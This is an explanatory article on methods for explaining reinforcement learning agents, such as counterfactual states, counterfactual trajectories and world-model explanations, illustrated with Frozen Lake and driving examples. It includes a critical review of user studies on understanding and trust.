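# Counterfactual, world-model and adversarial explanations of reinforcement learning agents, and user trust

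## What does it mean to explain a reinforcement learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers have used it for board and video games, robots and communication networks. They also use it to tune large language models to human preferences (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can tell just by reading its parameters why the agent chose a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in the field and found no agreed way of classifying them.

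Three approaches are most relevant to people who have to deal with an agent they did not build. Researchers can look for a change that would have led the agent to act differently. They can use a learned model of the agent's environment to show what the agent predicts will happen. They can also put the agent in unfavourable or altered surroundings to show where its behaviour fails.

### A frozen lake

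A toy problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In *Frozen Lake*, a standard test environment from the Farama Foundation, an agent has to cross a grid of ice from the start (S) to the goal (G) without falling into a hole (H). Dots mark plain ice. The cell marked C is also plain ice, and it will come up often.

```
S  .  .  .
.  H  .  H
.  .  C  H
H  .  .  G
```

The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. On the lake, it is a number from 0 to 15 that gives the agent's position. The *actions* are left, down, right and up. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. On the lake, it is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for anything else, including falling into a hole. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole or has taken 100 steps.

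The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability one third and slides to each side of that direction with probability one third. If it slides against the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. An agent that chooses down at C may land below C, to the left of C, or in the hole on the right. The chance of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a, is called a *transition probability* and written p(s′ | s, a).

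A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Here it consists of eleven arrows, one for each cell that is neither a hole nor the goal. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one attempt at the crossing.

The *action value*, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. The lake gives a reward only at the goal. Dive into Deep Learning's *Dynamic Programming* explains that the value of a cell is therefore the chance of reaching the goal from there, with successes that take more steps counting for less.

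If we ignore the discount and the step limit, and the agent plays as well as possible after its next move, its chance of reaching the goal is 16/17 from the cell below C, 14/17 from the cell to the left and 9/17 from the cell above, which lies between two holes. The value of each action at C is the average of this chance over the three places where the agent may land.

| Action at C | Possible landing places | Action value |
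|---|---|---|
| Left | left, above, below | 0.76 |
| Down | below, left, hole | 0.59 |
| Right | hole, above, below | 0.49 |
| Up | above, left, hole | 0.45 |

An agent does not start out with such a table. In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects one estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

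Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent landed in, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and an estimate based on one more step of experience, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. If all the estimates start at zero, the first successful crossing changes only the entry for the final step. Value then spreads back towards the start over many attempts.

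A table for sixteen cells and four actions holds 64 numbers, few enough for a person to read. An agent that works from camera images encounters far too many states for a table, so it uses a neural network instead. This is called deep reinforcement learning, and it creates most of the need for explanation.

### Why a classifier is easier to explain

A policy takes a state and returns an action, much as a classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) acknowledge this similarity and accept that many methods built for classifiers work on a policy with little change. One example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. But a saliency map covers only the current state, and much of the reason for an action may lie outside it.

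Part of the reason for an action can lie in the future. Left is the best action at C partly because the cell above C is worth 9/17, a value that assumes the agent will play well from there. If the agent's policy made mistakes between the two holes, left at C would be worth less even though nothing at C had changed. Reasons can also lie in the past. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. If someone asks why the agent is moving right, a helpful answer might be that it picked up the blue key some time ago, or that the blue lock is in that direction. If the route crosses dangerous ice, the reason might be that the agent's training put speed ahead of safety.

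Chance also makes the agent harder to explain, because a good choice can have a bad result. A user who sees the agent fall into a hole can't tell from the fall alone whether it made a mistake. In the cell above C, even the best action drops the agent into a hole one time in three. From the start, perfect play with no time limit fails three times in seventeen.

Anyone with a labelled photograph can see that a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, but a reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards, and nobody tells it the correct action in each state. Explanation methods for classifiers also often search the training data for realistic alternatives to an input, and an agent has no ready-made data set to search. Choosing a state that resembles the original doesn't ensure that the alternative is realistic. In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an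 interview, Gajcin gives the example of a chess position that looks much like the one on the board but that no legal sequence of moves can reach.

### Why this and not that?

People rarely want a complete account of an action. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask why something happened are asking why it happened rather than something else. He calls the event that occurred the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". A *contrastive explanation* answers the question by comparing the two.

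What counts as an answer depends on the foil, the alternative that the event is compared with. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either. Contrast also makes explaining easier, because the explainer only has to give the difference between the two cases. Having six legs does not make an animal a beetle, but it is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". People often leave the foil unstated, however, and then somebody has to guess it.

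In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay trained a Q-learning agent on this lake map, and its policy chooses down at C. There is a good reason to choose down rather than up. Both actions risk the hole and both may end on the left, but down may also reach the cell beside the goal, while up may reach the cell between two holes. There is no good reason to choose down rather than left. The two actions share two landing places, and the third is a hole for down and ice for left, so left cannot be worse, however the agent plays afterwards. The cause may be limited experience, as the agent learned to keep away from the top right of the map and may never have discovered the value of the cell above C.

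For classifiers, the best-known explanation of this kind comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the facts behind a decision and a change to them that would have led to a different one. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which Wachter and his colleagues describe using a philosophical term, the "closest possible world". Nobody has to inspect the model or understand how it works. The applicant learns something about why the loan was refused, gains grounds to contest the decision, and knows what to change before applying again.

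Wachter and colleagues make two qualifications that also matter for agents. First, the smallest change is not always the most useful one to report, because some facts are harder to alter than others, and several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. Second, a counterfactual explanation describes the decision-maker rather than the world. If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust even though it is a poor reason to trust anyone.

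Miller's foil is a different outcome, while the counterfactual in the loan case is a different input. If an agent moves down, moving left is a foil. The matching *counterfactual state* is one close to the real state in which the policy would choose left. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that the few existing methods for agents mostly translate the loan case directly, replacing the applicant's details with state features and the bank's decision with an action. They consider this translation too narrow because it leaves out goals, competing objectives and outside events.

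### One decision or the whole policy

All the examples so far explain one action in one state. Researchers call such explanations local, and those that cover the agent's overall behaviour global. Saulières adds a type in between, which explains a particular sequence of the agent's interactions with its environment.

One way to explain a whole policy is to train a simpler, readable model to imitate it. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree that copied an agent in a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to read, and the tree never matched the original network. Another way is to show the user a selection of important moments. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest action values, which is how much expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best. On the lake, with the values used above, that gap is zero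 at the start, where no action is better than another, and 0.31 at C, so a summary would include C and skip the start.

The two scopes suit different purposes. Someone investigating an accident needs to know about one decision, while someone considering whether to use the agent at all needs to know about the policy. Knowing about one does not automatically provide knowledge of the other. A correct account of the choice at C does not explain the other ten arrows. It also does not show how much the arrow at C affects the outcome. If every other arrow is the best available, choosing down at C cuts the chance of a successful crossing from 14/17, about 82%, to 5/8, or 62.5%.

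### Who is asking

A developer who discovers the bad arrow can change how the agent is trained. The standard lake gives the same reward for falling into a hole as for standing on ice, so the developer might add a penalty for falling, or make the agent practise around C, and retrain it. Most users can't do this, so Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, ask what would make an explanation actionable for someone who cannot alter the policy. They answer that such a person can still alter the surroundings. They imagine a robot whose behaviour depends on the colour of a pallet, which its user had not realised. Once an explanation reveals this, the user can change the pallet. On the lake, the user might put a fence in front of the hole beside C.

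The two groups also phrase their questions differently. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers would want to know which inputs or parameters led to the failure so they could fix it. Other people would ask whether the car had failed to recognise the pedestrian.

A user can also decline to rely on the agent, and an explanation that only ever raises confidence removes that option. More trust is better only where the agent is reliable, and Miller notes that an explainer that aims to win trust may come to favor a persuasive answer over the true cause.

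### Three questions to ask on the ice

Suppose that a user watches the agent reach C, choose down and slide into the hole. The user could ask about a different situation (in which nearby cell would the agent have chosen left?) or a different action (where would it be now if it had gone left at C?). An answer to the second question is a *counterfactual trajectory*, the course events would have taken had the agent acted differently. The agent's state contains its own position but nothing about the holes, so filling in a hole would leave the arrows unchanged until the agent trained again. Many people would wrongly guess that the agent would have acted differently had the hole not been there.

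The user could also ask what the agent expected to happen. The answer is not in a table of action values, which stores only totals of future reward. It requires a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For the lake, this could be a tally. After 300 tries of down at C, it would show roughly a hundred landings in each of three places. For an agent that works from images, the world model is a neural network. Singh and colleagues explain that some agents learn a world model during training and practise inside it, which saves slow or costly trials in the real environment. Others, including the plain Q-learner, have none, so an explainer has to train one separately. In either case, saying that the agent "expects" something means only that the model predicts it, and the model can be wrong.

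A user could also ask for the worst that can happen. To show this, Saulières and colleagues treat the ice as an opponent that picks every slide to make the agent fail. This is one form of *adversarial explanation*. The term has no settled definition, but it covers explanations of how an agent behaves when someone chooses or alters its situation to make it fail. When their agent starts from the cell just below S, it ends up in the hole beside C, because C is the only place where its policy leaves it at risk of sliding into a hole. The shortest route to that hole takes four slides, each with a probability of one third, so ordinary ice would produce that exact run once in 81 attempts on average.

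## What change in the situation would have changed the agent's action?

Write π for the policy, so that π(s) is the action the agent chooses in state s. If the agent chose a, and a user wonders why it did not choose a′, the counterfactual state s′ is the solution to this problem:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

Here d is the distance between two states. A user with no particular alternative action in mind can replace the condition with π(s′) ≠ a, which allows any action other than a. The formula doesn't specify how to measure the distance or which states count as candidates, and different choices can give very different answers.

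### A car that brakes

Suppose a car's policy is to brake whenever its distance from an obstacle, in metres, is less than twice its speed, in metres per second. At 10 metres and 8 metres per second, the car brakes because 10 is less than 16. It would not have braked if its speed had been 5 metres per second at the same distance, or if its distance had been 16 metres at the same speed. Which of these two states is closer to the actual one depends on how we weigh a change in distance against a change in speed.

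| How to measure the change | Nearest state in which the car does not brake |
|---|---|
| Add the two changes, with speed in metres per second | distance 10, speed 5 |
| Add the two changes, with speed in kilometres per hour | distance 16, speed 8 |
| Straight-line distance, with speed in metres per second | distance 11.2, speed 5.6 |

Switching to kilometres per hour reverses the answer because a drop of 3 metres per second becomes 10.8 kilometres per hour, a bigger number than the 6 extra metres. All three answers are true of the same policy, but a user who sees the first will probably conclude that the car was going too fast, and a user who sees the second will conclude that it was too close.

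The nearest state may also be one that the car cannot reach. Suppose the obstacle stands still and braking reduces the car's speed by 6 metres per second every second. The car slows to speed 5 after half a second, but by then it is only 6.75 metres from the obstacle and still has to brake. It releases the brake after about 0.9 seconds, at distance 5.2 and speed 2.6. If we add up the changes in distance and speed, this state is more than three times as far from the original as "distance 10, speed 5", but the car actually reaches it.

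The same thing happens on the frozen lake. States 3 and 4 have consecutive numbers, but state 3 is at the end of the top row and state 4 is at the start of the row below, so the agent needs at least four moves to get from one to the other.

The usefulness of a counterfactual depends on what the user wants. "It would not have braked at speed 5" correctly describes the policy and helps a user who wants to approach the next obstacle differently, but it does not help one who wants to know what can still happen now.

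### Redrawing the screen

When the situation is described by two numbers, anyone can work out on paper what change would alter the action. An agent that plays an Atari video game receives thousands of pixels, and searching them for such a change tends to produce either noise or a change too small to see, which is an adversarial example rather than an explanation. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried a pixel-based method designed for classifiers and got screens that were either identical to the original or covered in "snow". Their own method, first presented in 2019, searches the network's internal representation of the screen instead.

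1. The researchers take a trained agent and divide its network in two. The first part turns a screen into 256 numbers, called the latent representation z. The second part turns z into a probability for each action.
2. The agent plays for 25 million steps, making a random move a fifth of the time. This supplies screens and the action probabilities that go with them.
3. An encoder network learns to compress each screen into 16 numbers, and a generator network learns to redraw the screen from those numbers and the action probabilities. With no further pressure, the generator ignores the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers are enough. The researchers therefore add a discriminator network that learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and they train the encoder to make that prediction impossible. The 16 numbers then describe the parts of the scene that have little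 to do with the action, and the generator has to get the rest from the action probabilities.
4. Another pair of networks, a Wasserstein autoencoder, translates z into a smoother space of 128 numbers. An ordinary latent space has "holes", regions that don't correspond to any realistic screen, and a search could end up in one.
5. To explain a decision, the search starts at the point w₀ that represents the real screen. It moves in small steps to a point w that makes the following sum as small as possible: ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′)). The first term grows as w moves away from the real screen. The second falls as the probability of the desired action a′ rises.
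6. The autoencoder and the agent's network convert the final point into action probabilities. The generator combines these with the original 16 numbers and draws the altered screen.

Distance here is measured in a space built from the agent's own network, so two screens are close if the network represents them similarly. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots. The altered screen has one fewer enemy and is paired with the action of moving right. In Seaquest, a game with one submarine, the generator once drew two submarines, although its training data contained no such screen.

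Olson and colleagues first asked thirty people without expertise in machine learning to rate how realistic Space Invaders screens looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, altered screens 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and altered screens was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result does not show that they looked equally real.

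In the main study, 60 people had to say which of two agents was flawed. Both agents scored about equally well, but the researchers had hidden the part of the screen showing the agent's own ship from one of them. Participants watched each agent play one game and guessed which was flawed. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and guessed again. Half of the participants saw explanations with altered screens, and the other half saw real screens. To choose each real screen, a program searched 25 million stored screens for those where the agent acted differently and picked the one closest to the original in the agent's latent space.

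| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Altered screens (30 people) | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) |
| Nearest real screens (30 people) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |

People who saw altered screens improved significantly, and the decline among those who saw real ones was not significant. The paper's own counts contradict the claim in one passage that the real screens also helped significantly. Nobody in the group with altered screens could name the flaw before the explanations, but 60% could afterwards. The study had no group that guessed twice without explanations, but practice is unlikely to account for the gain, because the people who saw real screens also guessed twice and did no better.

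Invented screens helped more than real ones because even 25 million real screens often didn't include a close match. The "nearest" screen might contain an extra alien or come from a new round. Some real screens also showed the ship in a different place, which hid the agent's flaw. The clue to that flaw was that the ship never moved in the altered screens for the flawed agent.

### Translating from one action to another

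*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this machinery with a simpler method. It sorts recorded screens into groups by the action the agent chose, such as all the screens where the agent went left. Turning a "left" screen into a "right" screen is then much like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra, which image-translation software can already do. The method uses StarGAN, which can translate between several groups.

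The generator, G, receives a screen and a desired action and produces a new screen. Training rewards it for meeting three conditions:

- A discriminator network, which learns to tell real screens from generated ones, should take the new screen for a real one.
- The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from a screen, and for the new screen it should predict a′.
- Translating the new screen back should restore the original, so the difference between s and G(G(s, a′), a) should be small. This discourages changes that are irrelevant to the action.

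The method requires only recorded screens and actions, so it works for an agent whose network nobody can inspect. But an agent visits some states repeatedly and uses some actions much more than others, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicates and random moves from the recordings and balanced the number of screens per action. When they skipped these steps for one agent, the share of new screens that led it to choose the desired action fell from 59% to 45%.

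*Validity* is the share of generated screens that make the agent choose the desired action. It matters because neither the method of Huber and colleagues nor that of Olson and colleagues runs the finished screen through the agent before showing it to the user. When Huber and colleagues did so for five agents, their own screens produced the desired action in 46% to 70% of cases, and screens made with the method of Olson and colleagues did so in 17% to 28%. The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so a random choice would match the desired one much less than half the time. Even with the better method, though, more than half of the explanations were false for at least one agent. The test may slightly understate validity. The agents take in four successive frames, but the generator draws only one, so the researchers fed each agent four copies of it, which removes all movement from the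 scene.

Two of the five agents came from the earlier Space Invaders study. For them, screens made by the older method produced the desired action only 17% or 18% of the time, yet such screens had helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, and that this was enough to reveal an object the agent could not see. If so, people can reach the right conclusion from explanations that are mostly wrong about the action, so success in a user study does not show that an explanation has *fidelity*, meaning it accurately reflects what the agent does.

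Huber and colleagues therefore set a harder task. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards, so that one mainly hunted blue ghosts, one went for power pills and one avoided ghosts. After exclusions, 81 people took part online. For each agent, they saw five important game situations and the action the agent chose, and had to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only the situations, while the other two could also move a slider to turn each situation into a counterfactual state.

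| Group | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| No counterfactuals (30 people) | 0.80 |
| Method of Olson and colleagues (28 people) | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL (23 people) | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than either alternative. The researchers had expected the older method to mislead people and only tested for that, so the gap between 0.80 and 1.18 is suggestive at best. Another reason for caution is that they excluded anyone in the counterfactual groups who never looked at a counterfactual, but had no equivalent rule for the group without counterfactuals. Each group started with 30 people. The group without counterfactuals lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven, and the 23 who remained may have been unusually diligent.

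Participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive as long as possible. The counterfactuals made no significant difference in this task, which requires knowing both what an agent pursues and which strategy works best. An aggressive Pacman agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, although people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score most. The counterfactuals did not make people more satisfied either. Those who saw the older type were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none, and people in both counterfactual groups complained of visual artifacts.

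### States the agent can reach

A generated state may be impossible, like the screen with two submarines, or it may leave the agent's action unchanged. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) avoids both problems by searching for a sequence of actions, A, that leads from the real state to one where the policy chooses a′, rather than inventing a state. This requires a copy of the environment in which to try the actions. *RACCER* replaces feature similarity with three measures, and lower is better for each.

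| Measure | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | number of actions in A | states a few steps away |
| Fidelity | 1 − product of the probabilities of the actions in A | paths the agent would be likely to take |
| Stochastic certainty | 1 − probability that the policy chooses a′ at the end of A | paths that work despite chance events |

The search minimises a weighted sum of the three.

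On the frozen lake, suppose the agent is at C and would choose the desired action only in the cell to the left. The plan "go left once" has a reachability of 1. It works only when the ice doesn't carry the agent up or down, which is one time in three, so its stochastic certainty is 2/3.

*Fidelity* here means only how likely the agent is to take the path, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that can open a door with a red or a blue key. It may be true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key. But if it always prefers the blue one, the user learns little from this about how the agent behaves.

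The probabilities come from applying a standard formula called softmax to the action values, so the measure depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on the agent's preferences. At C in the frozen lake, softmax gives the best action, left, a probability of 30% and the worst, up, 22%, so a path that starts with the worst move scores almost as well as one that starts with the best. If the reward for reaching the goal were 10 instead of 1, the probabilities would be 77% and 3%, although the best policy would be the same.

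The search builds a tree whose root is the real state. Each branch is an action, and each new node is a state that action can lead to. In every round, the program follows the branches down to a promising node, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. It then tries every action from there, calculates the weighted sum for each resulting state, and passes the results back up the tree to guide the next round. To estimate stochastic certainty, it plays the same sequence of actions ten times and counts how often the policy then chooses a′. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the policy chooses an action other than a′ and returns the best remaining state.

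Every state it returns is therefore possible and has the right action, but sometimes it returns nothing. It found an answer for about 75% of the questions in a small grid game and about 81% in a version of Frozen Lake. Most of the failures were for actions that a well-trained agent would never take in any state it could reach. GANterfactual-RL always produced an answer, but only 58% of its answers in the grid game and 46% in Frozen Lake had the right action. It was designed for images, though, which neither game uses. On the three new measures, it scored at or close to the worst possible value, which the researchers assigned to any state they could not find within 20 actions.

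Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online for the user study, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. In the game, an agent has to shoot a dragon, sometimes after chopping down trees or walls that block its line of fire. Participants saw ten states for each of two agents, with counterfactual states from either RACCER or GANterfactual-RL. They then predicted what the agent would do in ten new states, without any explanation.

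The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one more correct prediction out of twenty. Every group saw counterfactuals, so the study doesn't show how much either method adds to watching the agent alone.

Participants had to choose between two agents, one that avoided heavily penalized actions and one that prioritized finishing quickly. The RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%. The RACCER group found its explanations more useful, detailed and complete, but no more trustworthy. Two studies with different games have now failed to show that better counterfactual states help people choose the right agent.

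Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, moved from games to a simulated bike-share scheme modelled on New York's. A self-adaptive system adjusts its own behaviour as conditions change. Here, the agent reads 38 numbers, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations, and decides how many bikes to move from one station to another.

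The researchers compared four methods on 100 important states: GANterfactual-RL (which they adapted to work without images), the original RACCER, and two faster versions of RACCER that replace the tree with an evolutionary search. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for a different past.

| Method | Plausible states | Time per explanation |
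|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | under a millisecond |
| RACCER | 100% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 71 seconds |

A state counted as "plausible" if it satisfied just three basic rules, such as that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. GANterfactual-RL broke at least one of these rules in 18% of cases. It also changed about 69% of the features, against 31% for the original RACCER, and a user can't easily learn much from an alternative that changes so many features. However, GANterfactual-RL answers immediately once it has trained for more than half a day, while RACCER can take up to three minutes to answer. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether any of these explanations help the people who run such a system.

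### Even if things had been different

The opposite kind of explanation points to a change that would have made no difference. A *semifactual* is a state unlike the real one in which the agent would still have chosen the same action. The car in the braking example would have braked even if the obstacle had been 15 metres away instead of 10. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a semifactual as the most distant neighbour with the same outcome, which turns the original formula around:

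maximise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a

Distance from the original state is not enough to identify a good semifactual. The car would also have braked at 100 metres per second, which is much further away, but nobody would find that surprising. Gajcin therefore requires a semifactual to be unexpected and persuasive, as well as plausible and reachable.

Semifactuals can describe the past or the future. On a farm, more rain last month might not have made the fruit any heavier, and more watering from now on might not either. Only the second fact helps a farmer decide whether to turn on the sprinklers. In a user study, participants rated Gajcin's semifactuals highly, but these semifactuals had no significant effect on how people perceived or understood the agent compared with those from an existing method.

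### What a crash depended on

A single counterfactual can mislead when several causes would each have been enough. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, deal with this problem for whole journeys rather than single actions. In their example, a self-driving car swerves through a field of obstacles and hits obstacle 6. They distinguish two kinds of explanation:

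- A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that would cause the same crash if all the others were gone. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are one such set, and so are 1, 5 and 6.
- A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal would prevent that crash. Obstacles 1 and 3 are such a set.

Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 then has the same effect. An investigator who removed one obstacle at a time would wrongly conclude that neither of these two contributed to the crash. However, obstacles 1 and 3 would not cause the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would prevent the car from hitting it, but this explains little. Engineers can use sufficient sets to reproduce a failure and necessary sets to avoid it. A sufficient set also provides a semifactual, namely that the car would have hit obstacle 6 even if every obstacle outside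 the set had been missing.

Checking every combination of obstacles takes too many simulations, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate how much each obstacle matters. An obstacle's *degree of responsibility* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it, so obstacles 1 and 3 each have a degree of 1/2. Their program removes random groups of obstacles, 50 times in all, and uses the results to rank the obstacles. It then removes obstacles in order of rank until the outcome changes, and puts back any that didn't need to be removed.

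In tests on two driving simulators, this always needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search, but the saving varied. The number of runs fell from 447 to 97 in one setting and only from 340 to 324 in another. The researchers then moved only the obstacles in a necessary set to create similar scenes without the original crash. In nearly every setting, these scenes were closer to the original scene than those from a random search or an earlier method.

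The definition counts the outcome as changed if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if the journey is still unsafe. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 9 would qualify. The paper doesn't specify whether the driving networks were trained with reinforcement learning, but the method treats the driver as a black box and would work the same way for an agent trained that way. The paper includes no user study.

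### Forcing a different action

The methods above change the situation and observe what the policy does. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) instead presents CAPS, a system that keeps the state the same and forces the agent to take a different action. CAPS first groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph with labels in plain English. It marks a group as critical if the policy's confidence in its action there is especially high. For each critical group, it forces a different action, returns control to the policy, and reports how many steps the agent needs to finish and how likely it is to fail.

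The graph itself clearly helped. In Mountain Car, a game where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, 87% of people who saw the graph correctly picked the agent's next action, compared with 3% of those who had no graph.

The evidence for the counterfactual part is much weaker. Liu and colleagues let students ask up to three "what if" questions about an agent and compared the students' confidence in understanding it before and after.

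| Environment | Confidence rose | No change | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (44 students) | 21 (48%) | 15 (34%) | 8 (18%) |
| Grid world (51 students) | 15 (29%) | 26 (51%) | 10 (20%) |

The paper's abstract reports that confidence rose for 68.2% of students, a figure that matches neither row. The students also saw the graph between the two ratings, and there was no comparison group, so the graph alone could have produced the change. Confident students also did not always understand the agent. Of the 31 students who started at the highest confidence level in the grid world, only 55% could correctly say how many steps the agent would take to finish.

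## What would have followed if the agent had acted differently?

An explainer can keep the situation the same, change the agent's action and compare what follows, rather than change the situation until the agent acts differently. CAPS compares two numbers, the steps needed to finish and the chance of failing. Other methods show the user more of the alternative course of events, and the explanation is the difference between this counterfactual trajectory and the agent's own. An explainer needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment to produce both trajectories.

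### Following the user's suggestion

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method. Its agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method produces an answer in five steps.

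1. The program turns the user's suggestion into a bonus, Q_I(s, a), for the suggested actions. The bonus fades with distance from the current state.
2. It adds the bonus to the agent's own action values, Q_t, to get Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). An agent that uses Q_f follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own policy.
3. A transition model simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps.
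4. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms a user can understand, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest".
5. The explanation lists the consequences that appear on the agent's path but not on the alternative one.

If the environment involves chance, the program can take the most likely transition at every step, which gives a single path for each policy. A danger with a probability of 10% at each step would never appear on that path. On the frozen lake, the three landing places are equally likely, so there is no most likely transition. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead show the full range of possible paths.

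In a survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose the more helpful one in each pair. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better. The grid was also so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless.

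A comparison also takes more effort to understand, because the reader must keep the alternative in mind. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared explanations that describe a policy completely with ones that describe only how it differs from a known policy. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. So although Miller found that people ask contrastive questions, contrastive answers may not serve them better.

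### Watching both outcomes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the agent's actual trajectory and the counterfactual one in the same video. The agent drives a green car on a busy highway. At a chosen moment, the program forces it to take its second-best action, returns control to the policy and records the next seven steps. In the video, a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone, alongside the path it took.

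The program picks the moments where the two trajectories end in states whose values differ most. Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing moments by the gap between action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This worked badly because changing a single action often makes little difference on a highway. The agent usually corrected the forced action at once, so the two trajectories looked almost the same.

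The studies used three agents trained with different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants watched four moments for each agent and judged which of two rewards had more weight. The explanations included COViz and reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into one bar for each type of reward. Each participant saw one type of explanation in the first study and all three in the second.

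| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination of COViz and reward bars did significantly better than either alone in both studies, and COViz and the reward bars did not differ significantly from each other. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but this can't explain the first study's result. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation as better than random guessing. If every question had two possible answers, as their example suggests, guessing would score 50% on average, and only the combination scored higher than that.

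Participants did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, participants who saw no explanation gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences were not significant.

### Which rewards attract or repel the agent

A video leaves the user to work out why one path is better. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to state the reason in a sentence. Suppose a robot takes the long way round a wall because the short way passes some stairs. Its action values combine the goal and the stairs into one number, so the reason is lost. The researchers therefore train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward c. It learns from the same experience as the agent, using this target:

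U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

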